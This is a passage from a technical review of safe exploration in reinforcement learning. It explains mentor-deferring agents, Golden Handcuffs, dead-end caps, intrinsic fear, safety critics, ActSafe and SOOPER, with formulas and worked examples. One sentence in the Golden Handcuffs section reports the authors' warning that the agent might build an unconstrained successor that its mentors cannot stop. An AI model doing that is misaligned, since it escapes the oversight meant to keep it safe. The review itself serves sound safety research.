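A third question was what weaker guarantee could replace asymptotic optimality. Cohen said he had no really good answer beyond the one in his paper, that the agent should match a mentor. The commenter suggested comparing the agent with the best algorithm in some limited class, but noticed that an obvious class, such as all reasonably fast algorithms, includes some that choose the perfect actions by luck.

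### Mentee, which lets a mentor explore

Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare their alternative to parenting. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring could lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck, until the child knows enough to judge which risks to avoid. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own initiative. Most of the time it chooses the action it expects to earn the most reward, and otherwise it lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose.

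Mentee keeps two sets of beliefs, one about the environment and one about the mentor's policy. It estimates how much both would change if the mentor took over for $m$ steps. This expected information gain determines the probability of deferring:

$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m}\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}V^{IG}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\}$$

Here $V^{IG}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ controls how readily it defers. The sum over $m$ covers lessons of every length because some things become apparent only after a long sequence of actions. Including estimates from recent steps keeps the probability of deferring up during a lesson, so the mentor has a real chance of finishing it. The fractions add up to 1, so the total is a valid probability.

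The paper proves two results for agents that discount the future at a constant rate. The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. In the long run, Mentee's value is also at least as high as the mentor's. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, and would switch to that policy if its own were worse.

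Mentee may surpass its mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. Although its exploration is as safe as the mentor, it could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly expects an unfamiliar place to resemble a familiar one.

The mentor has to avoid danger but doesn't have to recognise it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter would prefer a mentor who blocks dangerous actions, if one could be trusted to spot them all. But they think that in a complicated environment, a disastrous sequence of actions may be so elaborate and unfamiliar that a person never carries it out, and for the same reason the person may not see what is wrong when an agent begins it.

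The test environment for Mentee was a ten-by-ten grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave 1 point three-quarters of the time. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps.

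The comparison heavily favoured Mentee, since the other agents had no access to anyone who knew where the traps were. It shows that an agent can perform well with little supervision from a safe but aimless mentor. It leaves open how Mentee would do with a mentor who sometimes makes mistakes, or in a world too large for it to keep explicit beliefs about every cell.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses the danger that Mentee leaves open, which is what the agent does while pursuing reward. The real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once it is used to high rewards, it therefore expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

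Here the penalty for novelty comes from the agent's beliefs, whereas methods for trained networks can subtract a novelty score from the reward. Like AIXI, the agent considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For any event that has never happened, one of these environments fits everything the agent has seen but gives a reward of $-L$ forever once the event occurs. This is the reverse of the imaginary heaven in the earlier proof. The agent can't rule this environment out, so the event looks dangerous to it.

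A mentor takes over in two cases:

- **The expected value falls to −1 or below.** Any mentor may then act until it recovers. If $L$ is 999, a 1 in 500 chance of getting −999 forever is enough to trigger this.
- **At random, so that the agent can learn from its mentors.** At step $t$, the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability $t^{-1/3}$, for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of $t$.

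The share of time under a mentor's control goes to zero, but it can do so very slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, mentors control about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth.

The safety guarantee depends on how simple an event is to describe. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can check whether $E$ has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own reward-seeking policy can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if

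$$n\log_2^2(n+1) > L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, the condition fails for $n = 1$, so a mentor has to be the first to cause $E$. If the mentors never cause a certain catastrophe, the agent never will.

The rule works like a visit count that measures danger instead of value. If $L$ is $2^{20}$, about a million, $K(E)$ is 10 bits, and $C$ is zero for simplicity, the agent has to leave the first 37 occurrences to its mentors. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, about as much as a dozen typed characters, $L$ would have to exceed $10^{30}$ for the agent to leave even the first occurrence to them. A larger $L$ also makes the agent more timid, and the proven limit on how often low expected value leads it to call a mentor rises in proportion to $L$.

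The agent also learns to perform well. If the real rewards are never negative, then for any mentor the agent chooses often enough, the number of steps out of the first $T$ at which that mentor would do noticeably better grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, for any $\epsilon > 0$. This resembles the forum commenter's suggestion, with the mentors as the limited class.

These bounds improve on those for a pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020, which judged its options by the worst of several plausible models of the world. They proved that the agent eventually matches a single mentor but gave no rate of convergence, and their safety bound, unlike the new one, weakened as the environment became more complex. Mentee's results also lacked a rate, and they included no safety guarantee for the agent's own choices.

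Another approach is to penalise an agent for straying from a trusted policy, as is common with language models. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail when the trusted policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a person would do, and proposes the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do" instead. The Golden Handcuffs agent satisfies a similar principle if its mentors have short descriptions, because $E$ can then be "an action that no mentor would ever take". A human mentor has no short description, so the required $L$ would be enormous.

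No computer can calculate the agent's beliefs exactly, so nobody can run it, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. A mentor may take over in a situation that it would never have entered itself, where its usual behaviour is no longer safe.

The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If $L$ is large enough, it would leave both unopened doors shut until a mentor opened them. That saves it from the drop, but it also keeps it out of the storeroom and prevents it from achieving anything its mentors can't.

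## Learned danger signals that hold exploration back

The Golden Handcuffs agent leaves both doors shut because it has never opened either. A danger signal learned from past failures is more selective. After an agent has fallen through one door, the signal can hold it back from that door while leaving it free to open the other. Such signals also run on ordinary computers, so researchers have tested them in games and on simulated robots.

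### Dead ends and the bridge effect

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied environments full of dead ends in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. A patent application by two of the same researchers, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), gives exact definitions. An undesired terminal state is one that never brings a positive reward, such as the loss of a life in a game. A dead end is a state from which the agent, whatever it does, will reach an undesired terminal state within a bounded number of steps and without any positive reward on the way. The number of steps may be random, and the agent may get no sign that it has entered a dead end.

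De Mari Pereira and de Barros (2026) point out in *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* that dead ends break a common assumption in the theory of goal-directed learning, that some policy reaches the goal with certainty.

An environment has the bridge effect if an agent acting at random is more likely to enter a dead end than to reach a positive reward, however many steps it takes. On a long bridge where half of the actions lead over the side, random exploration fails as it did in the earlier example that required twenty correct choices in a row. A count bonus could make this worse, because it would reward the agent for passing through rarely seen states during a long fall.

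### A cap on each action

Fatemi and colleagues proposed a condition called security. The more likely an action is to lead to a dead end, the less often an exploring agent may take it:

$$\sum_{s' \in S_D} T(s,a,s') \ge 1-\lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \eta(s,a) \le \lambda$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, $S_D$ is the set of dead ends, and $\eta(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses $a$. If an action leads to a dead end 90% of the time, the agent may choose it at most 10% of the time.

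The agent doesn't know these probabilities or where the dead ends are, so it learns a second value function, $q_e$, alongside the one for its task. The reward for $q_e$ is −1 for reaching an undesired terminal state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Once the agent has learned $q_e$ accurately, $-q_e(s,a)$ is the probability of eventually reaching an undesired terminal state after taking action $a$ in state $s$, assuming the agent does its best to avoid one from then on. A dead end has a value of −1 regardless of how many steps remain before the undesired terminal state.

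The agent is secure if it takes each action with probability at most $1 + q_e(s,a)$. If an action leads to a dead end with probability at least $1-\lambda$, then $q_e(s,a)$ is at most $-(1-\lambda)$, so the agent takes that action with probability at most $\lambda$.

Take an agent on a bridge in a crosswind, which sometimes blows it off and sometimes blows it back on:

| Action | Chance of disaster | $q_e$ | Cap | Probability in a secure random walk |
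|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Back | 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Left | 100% | −1 | 0 | 0% |
| Right | 90% | −0.9 | 0.1 | 5% |

A secure random walk divides each cap by the sum of the caps, which is 2 here. An agent that chose evenly among the four actions would doom itself on half of its steps, while the secure one does so on 9%. However, some sets of caps can't be satisfied by any policy. If there are only two actions and each carries a 60% risk, the caps add up to 0.8, but the probabilities a policy assigns must add up to 1.

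### How many falls the cap requires

Every $q_e$ starts at zero, which Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call a "presumption of innocence". After each step, the agent moves $q_e(s,a)$ towards

$$r_e + \max_{a'} q_e(s',a')$$

where $r_e$ is the reward of −1 or 0, and the second term is zero if the episode has ended. The maximum makes the danger signal itself optimistic, because one untried action in the next state is enough to make that state look safe.

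This can take many falls. Suppose a fall from one point on the bridge passes through ten states, each with four useless actions, and the agent replaces each old estimate completely with the new one. It takes four falls to learn that all four actions fail in the last state, and four more for each state above it. The value of stepping off the bridge stays at zero for the first 40 falls and becomes −1 on the 41st. Replaying old experience would reduce the number of falls needed, and the agent would learn about other steps off the bridge more quickly if they led into the same ten states.

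Under standard conditions, the agent still learns the true value of every action for its task, even though it stops visiting dead ends. It loses nothing by avoiding them because dead ends, by definition, contain no positive reward. The asymptotically optimal agents in the theorem could not safely ignore untried actions in this way, because one could always lead to a reward.

In the bridge experiment, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri compared an agent that explored by secure random walk with agents that used epsilon-greedy, Boltzmann exploration (which chooses better-looking actions more often) or a count-based method. On bridges of length 11 to 15, the other agents could need millions of episodes to learn a reasonable policy. The secure agent learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer than 3,000 episodes. On the bridge of length 11, it learned fastest when it explored on every step, never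 acting on what it had learned about the task.

The count-based agent's poor result is the most relevant here because its exploration ignored where the dead ends were. But Fatemi and colleagues measured training episodes rather than falls, and fewer than 3,000 episodes could still include many falls. They also extended the method to deep networks and tested it against standard benchmarks on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

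### Intrinsic fear and the problem of forgetting

An agent that stores what it learns in a table will remember a danger such as a cliff, but one that uses a neural network may forget it, because the same weights store everything and each update can disturb old knowledge. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting cycle. As the agent learns to avoid catastrophes, they become a vanishing share of its training data. The network then forgets them, the policy drifts back, and the agent has to experience another catastrophe to relearn this. Lipton and colleagues compare the cycle to a self-driving car that must periodically hit pedestrians to remember not to. A larger penalty doesn't help once the examples have left the agent's memory.

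The cycle could be worse for a curious agent. The network that computes its novelty bonus may also forget, so a hazard the agent has long avoided could lose its penalty and regain its bonus.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a separate network, the fear model $F$, trained to predict whether a catastrophe will happen within a set number of steps. When one happens, the agent stores the states just before it in a danger buffer, and it stores other states in a safe buffer. It never discards the danger states, which is affordable because catastrophes are rare. Half of every training batch comes from each buffer. The agent then subtracts the fear model's output from the usual learning target:

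$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear, and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the security condition.

Drawing equally from the two buffers makes the fear model overestimate risk. Suppose an agent has stored 10,000 states, 1,000 of them beside a skull, and 50 of those came just before the agent died. The real risk beside the skull is 5%. But states beside the skull make up the whole danger buffer and only 950 of the 9,950 states in the safe buffer, so a classifier that fits the balanced batches perfectly will give them a 91% probability of danger. This makes the agent more cautious, but the model's output is no longer a literal probability.

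The penalty changes the task and can lower the agent's reward, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, an agent that learns perfectly with an accurate fear model loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.005 per step. The limit is of little use when the best route runs beside a hazard, as in much of *Montezuma's Revenge*. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limit is 2, which exceeds the maximum possible average reward of 1.

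Their experiments counted every lost life as a catastrophe. On two simple tasks, agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely, while standard DQN agents kept returning to them. The agent with intrinsic fear scored higher on *Seaquest*, and on *Asteroids* it scored higher and died less often. The largest improvement was on *Freeway*.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make the exaggeration deliberate and concentrate it on actions that the agent has rarely tried. They use a safety cost of 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. Their safety critic, $Q_C(s,a)$, estimates the probability of failure, and training minimises

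$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q_C] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_C - y)^2\big]$$

The last term fits the critic to $y$, the ordinary estimate of risk from the agent's experience. The first term raises the estimate for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. If the critic were a table, the minimum would be at

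$$Q_C = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\mu(a|s)$ is how often the agent took that action in the past. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05, the ordinary estimate of risk is 0.1, and the agent wants to take an action half the time that makes up only 5% of its data for that state. The ratio is 10, so the critic's estimate rises to 0.55. As the agent gathers data on the action, the ratio approaches 1 and the extra risk disappears. For familiar states, this is close to the opposite of a novelty bonus.

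Before acting, the agent draws a candidate action from its policy and rejects it if the estimated risk is above a threshold. It draws up to 100 candidates, and if all of them are above the threshold, it takes the least risky one. The threshold tightens as the recent failure rate approaches the permitted rate. The agent also limits how much its policy can change in each update, because a large change would move the policy away from the data the critic was trained on.

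Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point and a car each had to avoid traps. A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of bounds in another. A four-legged robot, which started with a controller that could already stand, had to walk without falling. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and it earned similar or higher rewards.

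With the permitted failure rate at 3%, the critic brought average failures close to zero much earlier in training than the other methods. Setting the permitted rate to zero still left quite a few failures, because a new critic makes large errors. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that an agent cannot avoid failure entirely when its only warning is the failure itself. They also prove that if the permitted rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, the total number of failures grows at most with the square root of the agent's experience. A hundred times more training would allow ten times as many failures. That may be tolerable for a robot arm pushing blocks, but it is little help for an agent that can fail only once.

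### A count that works as a penalty

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that ordinary safety critics tend to underestimate cost, which makes actions look safer than they are. An agent looking for the action with the lowest estimated cost favours actions whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 9 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9.5. Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two standard methods with real costs averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found consistent underestimation in several environments.

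Their method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), adapts a pseudo-count from an earlier novelty bonus. It keeps a memory of unsafe states, each compressed by a fixed random projection, and charges the agent an intrinsic cost for resembling them:

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{\xi}{d_i^2 + \xi}}$$

The sum covers the stored states nearest to the current one, $d_i$ is the distance to each, and $\xi$ is 0.001. With ten neighbours, the cost before rescaling is 3.16 if all are identical to the current state, 0.95 if they are 0.1 away, and 0.10 if they are 1 away. The cost grows like $\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ encounters with the same danger, unlike a novelty bonus, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ visits.

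The agent trains its critic on the real cost plus a weighted intrinsic cost. The weight rises when the critic has been underestimating costs and falls when it has been overestimating them. The weight also shrinks over training so that the estimates settle. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, MICE significantly reduced constraint violations and earned about as much reward as the methods they compared it with.

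MICE fills its memory from the policy's previous round of experience, whereas the fear model keeps every danger state. This keeps the memory relevant to what the agent is doing now. But an agent that has behaved safely for a while may have few unsafe states left in memory, which could bring back the cycle that Lipton and colleagues described.

### Showing an agent the disasters

An agent can learn what is dangerous from recordings of failures instead of having to fail itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a safety critic on recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour before the agent starts to explore. They also train a recovery policy solely to avoid failure. When the agent proposes an action the critic rates as too risky, the recovery policy acts instead.

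The critic estimates whether the recovery policy, rather than the exploring agent, could still prevent a failure. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a learner driver who keeps leaving a narrow road and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the learner can stay on the road and improve. The agent therefore has to avoid only states that even the recovery policy could not recover from, which leaves it as much room to explore as safety allows.

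Zhang and colleagues prove that this method can keep the agent out of all dead ends if nothing in the environment is random, every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps, and the critic is exact. The discounted cost is then zero for a safe state and at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ for a dead end, so a threshold can separate the two. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $H = 10$, the cost of a dead end is at least about 0.39. In their experiments, the trained agents had fewer violations and performed better than leading methods. But the critic can be exact only where the recordings cover what the agent will meet, and it stays fixed while the agent explores.

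*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, by Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, applies the idea of dead ends to medicine, where experimenting on patients is unacceptable but records of disasters already exist. A robot entering an unexplored building has no comparable records to learn from.

### Where the danger signal has no data

A novelty bonus is largest where the agent has the least experience, and that is where these danger signals are least reliable:

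| Method | Estimated danger where there is no data |
|---|---|
| Secure random walk, with a table | Zero, so the cap is 1 |
| Intrinsic fear | Extrapolated from states the agent has visited |
| Conservative safety critic | Raised for rarely tried actions in familiar states, extrapolated in new ones |
| MICE | Almost no added cost unless the place resembles a stored unsafe state |
| Dead-end avoidance and recovery | Extrapolated from the recordings |

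An agent with a count bonus and a secure cap would earn the full bonus for opening either of the two unopened doors, and the cap would not discourage it from opening either. The agent would fall the first time it opened the door to the drop, and the cap would help only after that. If the drop ended the episode at once, a single fall could reduce the cap to zero, whereas the agent with only a bonus in the earlier example fell between 9 and 830 times. Without resets, this improvement would come too late because the agent could not try again after its first fall.

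Generalisation offers the best hope of recognising a hazard on the first encounter. A network that has learned from a fall at one ledge may recognise the next ledge, and data from the loss of one robot could help train all the others. This works for hazards that resemble earlier ones, but a novelty bonus steers the agent towards unfamiliar places. The conservative critic comes closest to solving this problem, but its training raises danger estimates only at states the agent has already visited, so it does not guarantee a high estimate in a room the agent enters for the first time.

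### Combining a bonus with a danger signal

A designer can give one agent both a novelty bonus and a learned danger signal. Fatemi and colleagues say their cap can be placed on any exploration policy, which would include a curious one. But the bridge experiment compared the count-based method with the secure agent instead of using it to guide that agent, and Lipton and colleagues' agents explored with epsilon-greedy.

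The agents that Burda and colleagues saw jumping over skulls would be a good test, and some arithmetic suggests that the choice of danger signal would matter. Suppose a skilled agent earns a bonus of 0.1 per jump and dies on 5% of its jumps. The secure cap on the probability of jumping is then 0.95, which hardly restricts the agent, because the cap is calculated for one jump at a time, as if the agent would be careful afterwards. Over 20 jumps, the agent has a 64% chance of dying. A limit of 3% on failures per episode would rule out even one such jump, once the critic had learned the risk. Intrinsic fear acts as a penalty, so its effect depends on its strength, $\lambda$. If the fear model's output rises from 0 to 0.91 beside the skull, any $\lambda$ above about 0.11 would outweigh the bonus for the jump, but a larger bonus would require a larger $\lambda$.

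An experiment should count an agent's first death at each new hazard separately from its later ones. Learned danger signals should greatly reduce the later deaths, but preventing the first would require a warning that grows stronger where the agent has little data, such as one based on its model's uncertainty.

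## ActSafe: seeking uncertainty inside a set of policies judged safe

A safety critic that learns from failures is least reliable in a room the agent has never entered, which is also where a good model of the world should be most uncertain. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses that uncertainty both to guide exploration and to limit it. In the first phase of training, the agent's only reward is its model's uncertainty, but it may choose only policies that would stay within a safety limit even if the model were wrong in the worst plausible way.

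### A limit that reward cannot buy off

ActSafe is designed for a constrained Markov decision process. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a safety cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ added to it. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

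For a robot heading to a destination, the reward might measure its progress and the cost might be 1 for each collision. If the designer subtracted collisions from the reward instead, a large enough bonus could outweigh them, as it could outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. With a separate limit on the cost, no amount of reward makes it acceptable to exceed that limit.

The limit applies to the expected cost, which is an average over everything that might happen in an episode. Suppose the cost is 1 if the robot is destroyed, and the limit is 0.01. A policy with a 1% chance of destroying the robot in each episode satisfies the constraint, but the risk builds up over many episodes, as it did at the rope bridge. A designer with only one robot would need a much lower limit.

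### One estimate with two uses

The agent does not know the dynamics $f^*$, the rule that determines the next state apart from random noise. After $n$ episodes, it has learned a model that gives a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The model is well calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction for every state, action and $n$. The agent treats all dynamics within that band as plausible, and they form the set $\mathcal{M}_n$.

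The uncertainty serves as the intrinsic reward, $r^i = \|\sigma_{n-1}(s,a)\|$, which leads the agent to states where its model knows least. It also determines the worst-case cost of a policy:

$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f)$$

Here $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $f$. Where the model is uncertain, the plausible outcomes include more harmful ones, so $P_n$ rises. The agent plans using the plausible dynamics that would take it through the most uncertainty, but it checks the cost against the plausible dynamics that would do the most damage.

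Finding the worst case exactly is impractical for large neural networks. The version of ActSafe for camera images approximates it by charging $c + \lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ at each step, where $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. Ignoring discounting, a policy with predicted cost $C$ and total uncertainty $U$ is then acceptable only if

$$C + \lambda U \le d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad U \le \frac{d-C}{\lambda}$$

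With $d = 25$, $C = 5$ and $\lambda = 2$, the agent may accept a total uncertainty of at most 10. A plan with an uncertainty of 30 would earn three times the bonus of a plan at that limit, but its worst-case cost is 65, so the agent must reject it. If experience on similar routes later reduces the plan's uncertainty to 10, the agent may follow it for a third of the original bonus. The agent can therefore never collect the largest bonuses, and it can enter an unfamiliar place only after its uncertainty about that place has fallen far enough.

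### How the safe set grows

ActSafe starts with a set of policies that somebody already knows to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. Following them makes the model more certain about what they do, and this allows the agent to judge similar policies that it has not tried. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$$

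$D$ is an upper limit on how much the cost of $\pi$ could exceed that of $\pi'$. It depends on how much the two policies' actions differ and on how abruptly the cost and the dynamics can change.

Suppose the limit is 10 and a safe policy has a true cost of 4. While the agent's worst-case estimate of that cost is 9, it can add only policies with a $D$ of at most 1. Once exploration lowers the estimate to 5, it can add policies with a $D$ of up to 5, and then continue from those. Curiosity therefore has a safety function here, because an agent that pursued only its task would collect data along routes it already prefers and might never learn enough to show that a better route is safe.

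In theory, each new policy can differ only very slightly from the old one. For example, if an episode has 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and smoothness constants of 1, then keeping $D$ at or below 5 limits the average difference between the two policies' actions to about 0.00005 per step. ActSafe acknowledges that this rule is difficult to apply when states and actions are continuous. Its practical versions keep no list of safe policies and instead test each candidate's worst-case cost under the current model.

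### What the theorem guarantees

The safety theorem relies on several assumptions. The agent must start with at least one safe policy. The dynamics and the cost must be smooth, so that a small change in the state or action has a limited effect. The noise must follow a normal distribution. The dynamics must also belong to a class of functions for which a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bar with each prediction, is well calibrated. Finally, the agent must know the cost function, so it can tell how harmful each outcome would be even though it is uncertain where its actions will lead.

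Under these assumptions, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. After enough exploration episodes, the agent can also find a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best in the part of the safe set it could reach. The number of episodes sufficient for this grows at least as fast as $T^6/\epsilon^2$, where $T$ is the episode length, so doubling $T$ multiplies that number by at least 64.

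ActSafe avoids the conflict that Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved between finding the best policy in every environment and staying safe by restricting itself to reachable policies. If every path of small changes from the starting policies to a better policy passes through unsafe ones, ActSafe never finds the better policy. Like the Golden Handcuffs agent, it would probably leave both unopened doors shut, unless it learned something in the corridor that ruled out a drop behind one of them.

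This method suits a gradual slope better than a sheer edge, where one more centimetre changes the outcome completely. On a slope, the agent can go slightly further each time and see how much harder it is to climb back. The smoothness assumption either rules out sheer edges or requires constants so large that the safe set hardly grows.

### Tests on pendulums and simulated robots

The experiments closest to the theory used Gaussian processes on two simple machines, a pendulum and a cart with a pole on it. The agent incurred a cost when the pendulum swung faster than a set speed or the cart rolled too far from the centre. The agents explored for ten episodes. As and colleagues compared ActSafe with OPAX, an earlier algorithm that seeks uncertainty without regard for safety, and with a version of ActSafe that planned using only the model's average prediction.

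ActSafe incurred no cost while learning, but the other two agents both incurred some. The version without pessimism is the more informative comparison, since it differs from ActSafe only in how it judges cost. In the pendulum test, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the range of positions and speeds well, but OPAX crossed the safety boundary. When the agents later had to swing the pendulum upright, ActSafe earned less reward than the others because of its caution.

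The image-based version ran in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. A simple robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, with a safety cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. This version measures uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of world models, the measure described earlier as a remedy for noisy televisions. Over 10 seeds (repeated runs with different random starting conditions), it broke the limit much less than three existing safe-learning methods on all the tasks. It earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA, which had much higher safety costs.

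These results leave out the start of training. An untrained neural network has no useful estimate of its own uncertainty, so As and colleagues gave every agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which nothing penalised unsafe behaviour. The warm-up is 4% of the five-million-step run, but it still amounts to 200 full episodes. They justify this on the grounds that an agent could collect such data under supervision in a controlled setting.

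A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another test, the agent practised for 300,000 steps before the researchers changed the gearing of its motor and the damping of the floor. ActSafe did not always adapt safely when they removed its pessimism and its log-barrier optimiser, which penalises a policy more heavily as it approaches the limit. Pessimism sometimes made the agent worse at its task. Even after the usual warm-up, the agent kept breaking the limit when a more common optimiser replaced the log-barrier one.

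Curiosity was most useful where rewards were rare. As and colleagues changed the three Safety Gym tasks so that the agent received little or no reward until it was close to succeeding. ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it broke the limit just once. In a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, it also needed less exploration than OPAX, which failed after a million steps of pure exploration and succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute this to ActSafe having a smaller region to search. The reward required the cart to be near the centre, and the constraint kept the agent close to there. The Mars rover also explored more under a safety constraint, but in its case this was because it avoided getting stuck.

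In the most realistic test, a simulated humanoid crossed a field of poles and incurred a cost of 1 for each pole it hit and for falling over. It started with a walking controller that someone else had trained. ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less often than OPAX and performed about as well.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE EXPLORATION VIA POLICY PRIORS*, object that ActSafe's agent spends its first phase training a policy unrelated to its task and may perform arbitrarily badly until that phase ends. Their algorithm, SOOPER, explores while it works on the task. A prior policy that is cautious and mediocre but safe takes over when the agent's exploration becomes too risky.

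Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may proceed. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the prior policy acts instead.

The agent plans inside its learned model, where a takeover ends the episode and gives a final reward equal to the least that the prior policy could plausibly earn from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can safely do better. At every other step it receives the task reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it needs no separate exploration phase. Under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, Wendl and colleagues prove that the limit holds in every episode with high probability. They also bound the total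 reward the agent loses while learning, which ActSafe's theorem does not.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that, from every state, the prior policy incurs no more cost than the best policy that respects the limit. A prior policy that is safe only along its usual route would not be enough, because it may have to take over in a state it would never have reached itself, as the mentors of the Golden Handcuffs agent may.

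Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. In simulation, it also stayed within the limit on all five tasks where the dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on.

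Robots had learned safely before, but with simpler controllers. According to the ActSafe paper, earlier safe-set methods gave good results on real systems but become impractical when a controller has more than a few parameters. The policies in the paper's image experiments had 750,000. The race car is better evidence for safe curiosity than any simulated robot, but it still learned in separate episodes. Wendl and colleagues list learning in one continuous run, without resets, as an open problem.

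### Spreading visits evenly, with exceptions

Another form of curiosity rewards the agent for dividing its time evenly among all the states it can reach, as measured by entropy. An agent that spends a quarter of its time in each of four rooms has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.24 bits. If one room is dangerous, an agent that maximises only entropy still spends a quarter of its time there.

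Subtracting a penalty for time in the dangerous room makes the agent's visits rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If its score is the entropy minus 10 times the share of its time spent in that room, the best policy still spends about one step in 3,000 there. Any finite penalty of this kind leaves some visits worthwhile, because each step in the room adds the most entropy when visits are rare.

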